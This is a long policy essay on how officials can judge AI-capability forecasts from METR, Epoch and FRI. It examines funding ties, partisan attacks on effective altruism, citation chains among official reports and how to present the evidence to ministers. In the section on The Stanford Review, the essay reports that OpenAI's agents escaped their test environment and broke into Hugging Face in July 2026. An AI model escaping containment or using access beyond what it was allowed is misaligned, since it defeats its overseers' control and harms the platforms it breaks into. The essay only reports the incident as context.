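The four senators who had fellows are a small share of the 100, but they had unusual influence over AI law. A fellow who drafts a senator's briefing notes can decide whether METR's seven-month figure appears in them and whether Naam's objection appears next to it. That shows access, but to show control, someone would have to compare what these senators said and proposed before and after the fellows arrived, or compare them with similar senators who had no fellow. Lazzaro's account includes neither comparison.

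The best-known source of fellows is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has had funding from Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon explains that it first teaches fellows how policymaking works. Fellows and possible host offices then interview each other, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. So no office has to take a fellow, and an office can presumably ignore one it dislikes. The weakness in this defence is that an office with no money for an AI specialist can choose only from those whom somebody else will pay for.

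The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* adds that Horizon's fellows have sometimes worked on policies that matter to effective altruists. It gives the example of limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many in the movement support. This is weak evidence of capture, since many people who have never heard of effective altruism also want to keep those chips from the Chinese military.

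Industry also lobbies the same offices. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. If 12 fellows cost $150,000 each, an invented but plausible figure, the fellowships would cost $1.8 million a year, or less than 3% as much. Comparing spending understates the fellows' influence a little, because they already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings. Still, the difference in spending makes it hard to believe that one funder controlled everything Congress heard about AI.

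Semafor reported in 2023, in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, that AIPI, a group focused on superintelligence, started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. No one outside AIPI can assess these donors without knowing who they are, whereas an official can look up a Horizon fellow's funder.

#### Advisers in London

Critics in Britain made similar accusations that autumn, as Prime Minister Rishi Sunak prepared to host the first global AI Safety Summit. Politico published a story on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on his AI plans. The journalistic non-profit The Citizens then looked into the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023).

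Some of the ties were to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and his Alignment Research Center, where METR began, was one of the government's partners for the summit. The Citizens reported that David Krueger, one of two expert researchers listed, had received about $2.3 million from organizations linked to the movement, but it didn't explain what the money was for.

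Other ties were to technology companies. Matt Clifford, who helped lead preparations for the summit, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, ran Mila, a Montreal institute that had received $10 million from Google in three awards and $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. If money determined Mila's views, Google, which gave about four times as much, should have had more influence than Open Philanthropy.

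The science department, which housed the taskforce, didn't answer The Citizens' questions about conflicts of interest. The taskforce's first progress report had said that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy. That may be true, but it does little to reassure anyone if the department won't explain the policy. None of this shows that the taskforce gave bad advice, but a minister could reasonably have asked for a second opinion from people outside both circles.

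Spiked, a British online magazine, went further and declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". Its evidence was that politicians had suddenly become interested in extreme risks from AI and that billionaires had paid to make such ideas respectable. The interest could have had other causes, such as the release of ChatGPT a year earlier. We would need to know who persuaded Sunak, and when, to tell these causes apart.

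The accusers also disagree about whom the supposed network serves. The Citizens says that talk of distant dangers helps big technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm they do now and possibly keeping out competitors. AlgorithmWatch also sees the movement as close to Silicon Valley. Most American critics on the right say instead that the network wants to cripple the industry with regulation. They could all be right that a small group has too much influence, but that influence can't both mainly protect the largest AI companies and mainly hold them back.

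#### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest, and concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

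A map like this can help an official who has received the same advice from six organisations find out whether they share a donor. It doesn't show whether the donor told them what to say, or how much of the $1 billion total went to forecasts. Epoch's listed donations equal only about 5% of that total, and most of the groups on the map don't measure anything.

Sacks's evidence is weaker than Weiss-Blatt's. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. But the two countries differ in their media, economies and politics, and people in each may answer pollsters differently. He would need to show that American opinion moved after the spending began, and that it moved most among people who had seen the material it paid for.

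Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work supports scientific progress, that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the extinction that worries the billionaires. That was a fair point in 2025, but a later Politico poll found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. His other argument, that some wealthy people's belief in a real risk is no argument against it, has held up better.

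The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* extends the charge to journalism. It notes that The Argument, a centre-left outlet, published several pieces critical of AI companies after receiving $1 million from Open Philanthropy. This is weak evidence that the money bought the coverage, because the grant was for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, and one of the pieces was about ChatGPT's effect on learning.

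The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, makes the accusation that most directly involves the forecasting groups. It claims that effective altruists ran a premeditated campaign to slow AI development after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the newspaper, the campaign included an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and Amodei's essay.

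Its evidence is mostly a list of connections: accounts on the EA Forum, former jobs, friendships, marriages and shared donors. The list would look much the same without a plan, because people who have worried about AI for ten years were always likely to speak up after an alarming incident. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with the departing researcher 18 minutes before he announced his resignation. That timing suggests planning, but it shows only that he had talked to a reporter first, not that METR knew about it.

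The Stanford Review doesn't identify an error in the 91-page investigation by METR and Redwood, which is the best place for a reader who suspects bias to look. It does raise one point that an official might reasonably follow up. Page Hedley, a senior adviser to FRI, also leads Guidelight, a non-profit that helped organise the open letter. FRI could answer the concern by saying whether he helps choose its survey questions or decide when to publish the results.

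### Whether the research serves one party

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research non-profit. He accused GovAI of breaking the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. He also wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

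Cruz cites fairly specific evidence of political work by GovAI. It was about to host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. It had spoken at a Senate forum, answered requests for comment from federal agencies and lobbied policymakers in person. A draft NIST guide to AI misuse cited it several times. The law exempts academic and scientific work, but Cruz points out that the exemption covers only organisations that do nothing else.

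His evidence of left-wing bias is that GovAI's website lists "unemployment" and "inequality" among the risks from AI. Politicians of every kind worry about unemployment. He doesn't name a finding that GovAI slanted or show that its work favoured Democrats.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) describes Cruz's letter as a request for a Justice Department investigation. In the letter itself, Cruz says that GovAI should register and asks the department for documents to help with his own investigation. GovAI replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would co-operate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

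Officials would have learned more from registration about who was speaking to them, but nothing about whether GovAI's research was sound. The case is still a warning to forecasting groups that also campaign. Epoch, which says it doesn't recommend policies, is less exposed to this kind of attack than the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040* scenario is openly a proposal to the US government.

A more common argument concerns the politics of the people involved. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found about 70% of effective altruists lean left. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, claims that the movement spent $5.9 billion over six years on left-of-centre causes, grants, lobbying and other political activity. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the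 group also claims the movement hired half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms to give itself cover, while its staff, donors and policy agenda remained overwhelmingly Democratic.

The $5.9 billion is nearly six times Weiss-Blatt's total because the two figures count different things, and neither measures support for forecasts. The claim about staff and donors is easier to check because US political donation records are public. The claim about cover is nearly impossible to disprove, because a group would be called partisan if it hired only Democrats and accused of hiding its partisanship if it also hired Republicans.

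Humans First, which campaigns for AI regulation, shows how difficult the labels have become to apply. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that received early funding from Open Philanthropy. Humans First relaunched in spring 2026 as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some Trump supporters called it a front for effective altruists. Kremer replied that Moskovitz hadn't given money to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was already separate from the center when she joined. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have powerful AI models examined and approved before release.

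Even if effective altruists had started Humans First to win over conservatives, Bannon and the others would still have had to agree. Members of both parties have also proposed AI laws. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced separate bills on the same day, according to The Stanford Review. It adds that both had taken donations from Anthropic. Those donations are a reason to ask about the company's influence, but they don't suggest that the issue is partisan.

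These examples are about AI policy and show only indirectly who uses the forecasts. The better argument against a partisan motive is that the forecasts don't support only one party's policy. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, senators can use that to argue for a slowdown if they fear AI, or for building data centres faster if they fear China. Vance, a Republican, could have concluded from the account of a race with China in *AI 2027* either that America should slow down or that it must win.

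That defence has limits, because whoever writes a scenario decides which choices end well, and a group can time a release to help one side in a vote. An official who suspects this could compare a group's publication dates with the legislative calendar and check whether the group's conclusions changed after the 2024 election.

### The campaign of September 2026

Attacks on effective altruism had been building for some time before they became something close to government policy in September 2026. In July, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) described the movement as the ideology of a Silicon Valley elite that treats people's preference for their own families as an evolutionary defect. Someone could accept all of this moral objection and still trust Epoch's count of data centres.

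Amodei's essay of 12 September also called for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him. Within days the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks revived his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump said that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) says the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

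The following week a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Its author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo blames the movement for building "the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei and his sister Daniela among the builders of its network. It also accuses the movement of putting foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. It raises abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds as well, but doesn't tie these directly to Amodei.

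Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother has said he isn't a member of the movement. Neither denial refutes Time magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to it. Singer disputes the accusations themselves. He says the memo exaggerates his importance and digs up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without showing that they influenced the movement. He also objects that Michael never explained what is dystopian about encouraging people to help others effectively.

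Singer doesn't address the administration's main argument, that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. Someone can believe that without misunderstanding effective altruism. But it is an argument about policy and has no bearing on how fast AI is advancing. If anything, it depends on rapid progress, because a race matters less when the technology is barely moving. Trump's claim that AI will never take over is itself a forecast, but it has no date or probability, so nobody can score it as they can score METR's.

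Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run companies that compete with Anthropic, all supported a slower pace, which also counts against the idea that concern about AI comes from one movement. They aren't neutral, since a slowdown could protect the leading companies from newcomers, but that motive would be commercial rather than ideological. Critics of the movement aren't all on the right. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor with an investment in an AI company who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

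Forlini sees the attacks as a way to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it turns into law, and reports a fear that the attacks could break up an emerging bipartisan agreement. Singer suspects they stem from a more specific grievance over Anthropic's refusal in February to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that act without human control. Both explanations are plausible, but neither a critic's bad motive nor a forecaster's ideology makes their claims false.

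If American officials react to a source's politics as the Spanish mayors did, Republicans may now discount a METR chart they would have accepted in August, and some Democrats may accept it too readily because Trump's allies dislike its source.

As reporters describe them, the Defense Department's post, the television interviews and the memo attack a movement and a company but don't instruct agencies to stop using work by METR, Epoch or FRI. They also don't show whether any agency has quietly stopped. Bass has demanded a congressional investigation of METR, but that demand is not itself an investigation. A researcher could measure the campaign's effect by counting how often impact assessments, committee reports and hearing transcripts cite the three groups before and after September 2026, and comparing the change with the change in citations of university research on AI. If citations of the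 groups fell while their data and methods stayed the same, the most likely cause would be damage to their reputation.

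## Weighing these forecasts against academic, agency and industry sources

In May 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute calculated the trend in METR's data itself, which few official bodies are on record as doing. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time of METR's 80% time horizon since late 2024 at 4.2 months, or four months if Claude Mythos Preview, then a new Anthropic model, is included.

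The institute compared this 4.2-month figure with one from its own tests of AI models on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. In February it estimated that the 80% time horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months over the same period. Because the institute assembled its own tasks, timed experts on over a third of them and ran the models, its estimate is new evidence about AI, while the 4.2-month figure is only a check of METR's arithmetic.

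Both results would still mislead in the same way if the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Both also depend on a small number of long tasks, and the institute has only six that take an expert eight hours or more.

The institute is open about such limits. It capped the amount of text models could process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. It reports that leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The estimate had also fallen quickly from eight months in November 2025, and two models released after February beat even the faster trend. An official who quoted the November figure in spring would have been badly out of date, even though it came from a government agency.

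### What other official documents do

The White House's economists relied on METR's estimate without recalculating it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) states that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months for six years. It cites METR's post of March 2025 and gives no uncertainty range. The chart beside this sentence includes models released up to November 2025, eight months after that post. The Council adds, however, that AI agents can't yet carry out substantial projects by themselves.

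It treats economic research more cautiously. It lists nine studies of AI's effect on GDP, with estimates from about 1% to more than 45%, and cites studies on jobs that contradict one another. Economists know where others in their field disagree but may not know about similar disputes over AI benchmarks.

The Council credits Epoch in seven of its first 13 charts. Discussing one of them, the Council writes that the United States has about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI. The text omits an important caveat, given in a note under the chart, that the data cover only 10–20% of the global total. If they cover 15%, the American share could in principle be anything from 11% to 96%. It is probably much closer to 74% than to either extreme, but the missing clusters may differ from the known ones, especially in countries that keep them secret.

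British officials were more careful with METR's figures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the 50% time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It warns in the next sentence that the benchmark is "task-specific, measured at partial reliability" and doesn't imply the same autonomy in real work. The office says its five scenarios are not predictions, and it doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

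The three documents imply different rates of growth. The Council gives a doubling time of seven months and the AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months. The Government Office for Science doesn't give one, but the rise it reports, from four minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, is about 7.5 doublings, or one every three months. Over a year, these rates mean growth of about three, seven and 15 times. All three come from METR's tests and none is a mistake. They differ because they cover different periods, and because the institute used the horizon for 80% success while the others used the one for 50%. A doubling time is therefore of little use in a briefing that doesn't also give the period and success rate.

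The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, used METR's trend to help build scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) draws on expert interviews and extrapolations of past trends to describe four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It concludes that the evidence can't rule out any of the four and assigns them no probabilities. In the future where progress continues, by 2030 AI can do many digital tasks that take a person a month, which is also what METR's original extrapolation implied. The paper carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

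The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their own predictions, so refusing to give probabilities was honest. But a finance ministry can't give equal weight in its budget to a plateau and to machines that surpass people at most things. Someone will have to assign rough probabilities later, perhaps a junior official with less expertise than the people who declined to.

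#### The European compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model may pose systemic risks if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends raising this threshold to 10^26, because the current one would catch too many older models that are probably harmless. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, released the paper as one of six outside studies to help put the Act into practice.

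They show how a regulator could check a developer's figure. For most language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in active use and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% less than a detailed calculation. That error is harmless here, since the model is far above the threshold either way. The formula and a second method, based on the hardware used, can differ by up to a factor of two when some details are missing, so a regulator would need to look harder at a model estimated at between half and twice the threshold.

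Erben and colleagues also used Epoch's data to forecast how many models would pass 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026. Their range runs from 25 to 2,007. That is too wide for a regulator to plan its staffing, but a single central number would have hidden the uncertainty. Their proposed threshold would also soon be out of date. They estimate that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, which means a tenfold increase for the largest models in 17 to 20 months. Growth that fast is a good reason to review the threshold twice a year, as they advise.

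Jaime Sevilla, one of the Commission study's four co-authors, also co-wrote the Epoch study of training compute that the Council of Economic Advisers cites. Another co-author, Lennart Heim, co-wrote a paper that the Commission's study relies on. That paper, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), argues that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny. The Commission gained expertise by hiring people who know the data best, but their study is not an outside check on Epoch. The Joint Research Centre prints a disclaimer that the content is not the Commission's position.

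| Document | Work it uses | Recalculates? | Hedges? | Second source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | METR's 80% horizons | Yes | Yes, at length | Yes, its own cyber tests |
| Council of Economic Advisers | METR's trend; Epoch's data | No | A little | Not for METR's trend |
| Government Office for Science | METR's 50% horizons; Epoch | No | Yes, in one sentence | Expert advice, but no other measurement beside METR's figure |
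| Hobbs and colleagues | METR's trend; Epoch's data | Extends the trend | Yes, and gives no probabilities | Expert interviews |
| Erben and colleagues | Epoch's data | Makes a new forecast | Yes, with a very wide range | No, and one co-author has written for Epoch |

These documents show that official bodies in Washington, London, Paris and Brussels cite the groups' work without requiring that a journal publish it first. Because they are finished documents, they don't show which sources officials considered and rejected, or whether anyone checked METR's data without mentioning it.

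### One measurement, many citations

An official who wanted to confirm METR's trend in the summer of 2026 could have found it in documents from the American and British governments and the OECD. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites it in its scenarios, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls it "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation". All of these sources rely on one set of tests by METR, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the trend.

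How confident the official should be depends heavily on whether the reports are independent. Suppose the official thinks a trend is equally likely to be real or false, and that a careful source is three times as likely to report it if it is real as if it is false. One report should raise the official's confidence from 50% to 75%, and four independent reports should raise it to 99%. If three of the four only repeat the first, confidence should stay near 75%, though it may rise slightly because each office had some chance to notice a problem.

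These sources can also draw on one another. Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the team that writes the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, for their input. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, their paper then contributed to the 2026 edition of that report. The Government Office for Science cites that edition, and it produced its scenarios with the AI Security Institute, one of whose staff had advised Hobbs and colleagues. Nobody hid these links, and most appear in the acknowledgements. This happens when a few dozen specialists advise every government, but it means that an official who has read all three documents has not consulted three independent sources.

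A dataset can also appear under two names. The Council of Economic Advisers cites the website Our World in Data for its count of 154 large American AI systems, while the chart below credits both Epoch and Our World in Data. Someone who read only the footnote might check the count against Epoch's and find that the numbers match perfectly, but a perfect match between supposedly separate sources usually means that one copied the other.

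Officials can avoid double counting by tracing each claim through the footnotes to the organisation that ran the models or collected the data, then counting organisations instead of documents. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, point out that AI is also improving at longer tasks in areas beyond software, such as using a computer and interpreting video, but they cite METR for this broader evidence too.

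Officials can check some philanthropy-funded estimates against independent sources. The AI Security Institute ran its own tests of open-weight models (those anyone can download) and found that models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models. An official with an estimate of this gap from Epoch could compare the two, and a disagreement would be informative because different people ran different tests.

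### Which source for which question

The four kinds of source have different strengths, and the entries below describe typical cases.

| | Speed | Access to company data | Independence | Review | Who holds it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting groups | Days to months | Some, on the companies' terms | Little company money, but few donors | Varies; often only internal | Critics and donors |
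| Academics | Months to years | Usually little | Often good, though some have company jobs or shares | Peer review | Other researchers and journals |
| Government agencies | Weeks to months | Often good | Free of donors, but not of ministers | Internal checks | Legislators, auditors and the press |
| AI companies | Immediate | Complete | None on their own products | Internal, plus invited outsiders | Customers, investors and regulators |

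METR and Epoch are usually the best place to start for judging how fast released models are improving, because they publish quickly and let others check much of their work. An agency is a better source on what a malicious user could do with an unreleased model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems, including their chemical and biological capabilities. The institute's staff tested Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer version, which was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

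Agencies have interests too. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers present the institute's work as "evidence, not speculation". The same announcement quotes Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Through her, the institute's findings can reach the prime minister directly, but she also works for the politician who may have to defend a policy based on measurements she is responsible for. This is a reason to want METR's results as well, though not to distrust the institute's cyber results.

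Official statisticians and academics are strongest on AI's current effects on the economy. The Council of Economic Advisers cites three figures for business use of AI. A Stanford University index reports that 78% of organisations used it in 2024, the payments company Ramp finds that 45% of businesses pay for an AI subscription, and the US Census Bureau finds that about 10% of firms used AI to produce goods and services in September 2025. The Census question is narrower, which explains part of the gap. The Bureau also surveys firms across the whole economy, whereas Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who may be unusually keen on new software. For a law that affects every employer, the Census figure is the better starting point.

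Only a company knows its own plans and internal results, so officials can't ignore industry sources, but they can look for an outsider who has tested a company's claims. OpenAI expected its revenue to roughly double every year from 2026 to 2028. The Council used an Epoch analysis to compare that forecast with the records of companies such as Google and Amazon, and found that none had grown nearly as fast from a similar size. Officials can use the comparison to judge how unusual OpenAI's forecast is, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

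Academics are the best source on whether a measurement means what people think it means, as in Fithian's reanalysis of METR's tasks. Officials who need a number this month should go to a forecasting group or an agency, then look for an academic who has criticised the method.

### Five dates for advanced AI

Forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level seem to disagree by more than 20 years. Two of the five forecasts below come from surveys, one by FRI and one by AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers. Two are personal estimates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in April 2026. The fifth is OpenAI's target.

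| Source | Event | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Kokotajlo | An automated coder | Mid-2028 | Personal forecast |
| Lifland | An automated coder | Mid-2030 | Personal forecast |
| AI Impacts | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | Survey of researchers |
| FRI | AGI | 2050 | Survey median, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

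OpenAI's date is a target, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. A target shows what a company is trying to do, not how likely it thinks success is, and an ambitious one can help attract staff and investors. The date is still useful evidence that OpenAI is spending money on automating research.

FRI's median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes the forecast look earlier than it is. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. For someone who accepts both figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the year by which they think AGI more likely than not must be later than 2050. The same calculation lowers the 25% chance of AGI by 2039 to 20%. Both results are approximations, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not be the one with the median answer to the other. Removing the assumption widens the gap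 between FRI's forecast and the early ones.

The forecasters disagree mainly about what happens after coding is automated, including how long AGI then takes to arrive. An automated coder, which can take over the programming work at an AI company, should come before AGI because it is much easier to build. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about a year after coding is fully automated, and at the slower pace that Kokotajlo and Lifland measured for 2025 it would take about 19 months. On their view, then, the different definitions account for perhaps two of the 20 years between Lifland's date and FRI's. But someone who expects AI to struggle with management, law or medicine long after it has mastered programming could accept Lifland's date for the coder and still expect AGI in 2050.

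AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence is eight years earlier than FRI's date for AGI, even though FRI's definition should be easier to meet in two respects. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas FRI's definition of AGI leaves out mainly physical jobs and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a person. The most likely explanations for the gap are that the surveys had different respondents and worded the question differently. For example, FRI's experts had to judge when most of their panel would agree that AGI existed, and a panel may take years to agree.

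Forecasts also depend on who answers, even within a single group. Kokotajlo and Lifland work for the same organisation, use much of the same evidence and define an automated coder the same way, but their dates are two years apart. They are two people who have made fast AI progress their life's work, while FRI and AI Impacts asked many people. But FRI's record shows that doing so doesn't guarantee an accurate date.

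Officials should not give a minister an average of these five dates, because the sources forecast different events. They can instead choose the event that matters for the policy and look up the probability each source gives of it happening by the year the policy has to work. For a pension reform that takes effect in 2039, a 20% chance of AGI by then is more useful than a median of 2050. Neither survey helps much with a 2028 cybersecurity budget, so officials should use the AI Security Institute's tests for that.

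### A model briefing note

The note below is one way to present METR's trend to a minister. It would fit on one page with room for a recommendation.

| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | The length of software tasks that the best AI models can complete with 80% reliability has doubled about every four months since late 2024. |
| Source | METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Donors fund it. AI companies give it free access to models but no money. |
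| What was checked | The AI Security Institute recalculated the doubling time from METR's data and got 4.2 months. Its own tests on different tasks, in cybersecurity, gave 4.7. |
| Strongest dissent | Ramez Naam argues that AI's ability to do real research tasks inside AI companies is growing much more slowly than its test scores. |
| Confidence | High that growth is rapid on tasks like these. Moderate that the doubling time is close to four months. Low that it will stay there for two more years, or that it applies to most jobs. |
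| What would change this | Growth of less than threefold over the next year, which would mean a doubling time of more than seven and a half months. New tests on longer, messier tasks that show a different trend. |

The claim specifies the kind of task, the success rate and the period, so nobody can turn it into a statement about AI in general. It also describes the past, so if the policy depends on the future, the extrapolation needs its own line, with lower confidence.

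The note lists only two organisations under what was checked, although many more have cited the trend. Adding the White House and the OECD would make the note look stronger without adding evidence. The note also identifies a dissenter and their argument so that the minister's staff can look it up, which they couldn't do if it said only that "some experts disagree".

The confidence line has three parts because a single rating would be wrong for at least two of the claims a reader might take from the note. In the last line, the official commits to a test in advance. Without it, supporters of the policy can explain away any slowdown, and opponents can treat one disappointing model as proof that the trend has ended.

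### How much evidence to ask for

Health officials expect randomised trials or careful observation of patients, while economic officials routinely act on forecasts from models that nobody can test in advance. AI forecasting is closer to economic forecasting. Requiring AI evidence to meet medical standards would exclude almost every statement about future capabilities, including predictions that AI will be harmless.

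The International AI Safety Report judges a source by its originality, its influence, and its openness about methods, limits and opposing views, as well as by whether it was peer reviewed. METR's work does well by these criteria, although influence is a poor test of quality when official documents keep citing one another.

Some researchers in AI policy argue that governments should produce better evidence instead of waiting for it. They want governments to encourage both developers and trusted outsiders to test models before release, and to make companies tell the public more about their safety practices. They also want officials to track the harm that AI does after release, as governments already do with cyberattacks. Many companies' terms of service now forbid outside researchers from probing a model's safeguards, and the proposals would give legal protection to those who do so in good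 faith. In May 2024, 350 researchers and campaigners signed an open letter asking for this protection.

These proposals would help officials judge the forecasting groups. For instance, if AI companies had to regularly publish figures on how their own staff use AI, an official could check whether time horizons predict real work instead of choosing between METR and Naam on trust.

The main objection to high standards of evidence is that they can become an excuse for doing nothing. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation for years, and oil companies misled the public about climate change although their own reports predicted severe harm. Both industries demanded more proof when they already had some of it. AI companies are in a similar position because they hold most of the data on how people use and misuse their models. If regulators can act only on complete evidence,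 a company can delay them by keeping its data private.

Acting early on little evidence has drawbacks too. If Erben and colleagues are right about the EU's threshold, a small regulator will soon spend its time on ordinary models instead of the few that matter. A fair standard of evidence would depend on the consequences of a wrong forecast. A requirement to report the size of a training run is cheap to comply with and easy to repeal, so one good METR or Epoch result may be enough to justify it. A ban on a kind of model could destroy a business, so it should require several sources that don't share data.

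Governments can also decide now what they will do if particular evidence appears, as they do in disaster planning. A rule might require stronger security at AI companies once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. Kokotajlo and a typical member of FRI's panel could both support this rule, since the panel member, who expects slow progress, would expect it to have no effect for years.

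Such a rule needs a test that can still measure models when they near the threshold. The longest task in the AI Security Institute's cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. If a government had tied new duties to a time horizon of 24 hours, the institute could not have reliably determined whether the model had reached it. The institute is now building harder tests, and a government that wants to use them to trigger new duties will have to pay for them before the models arrive.
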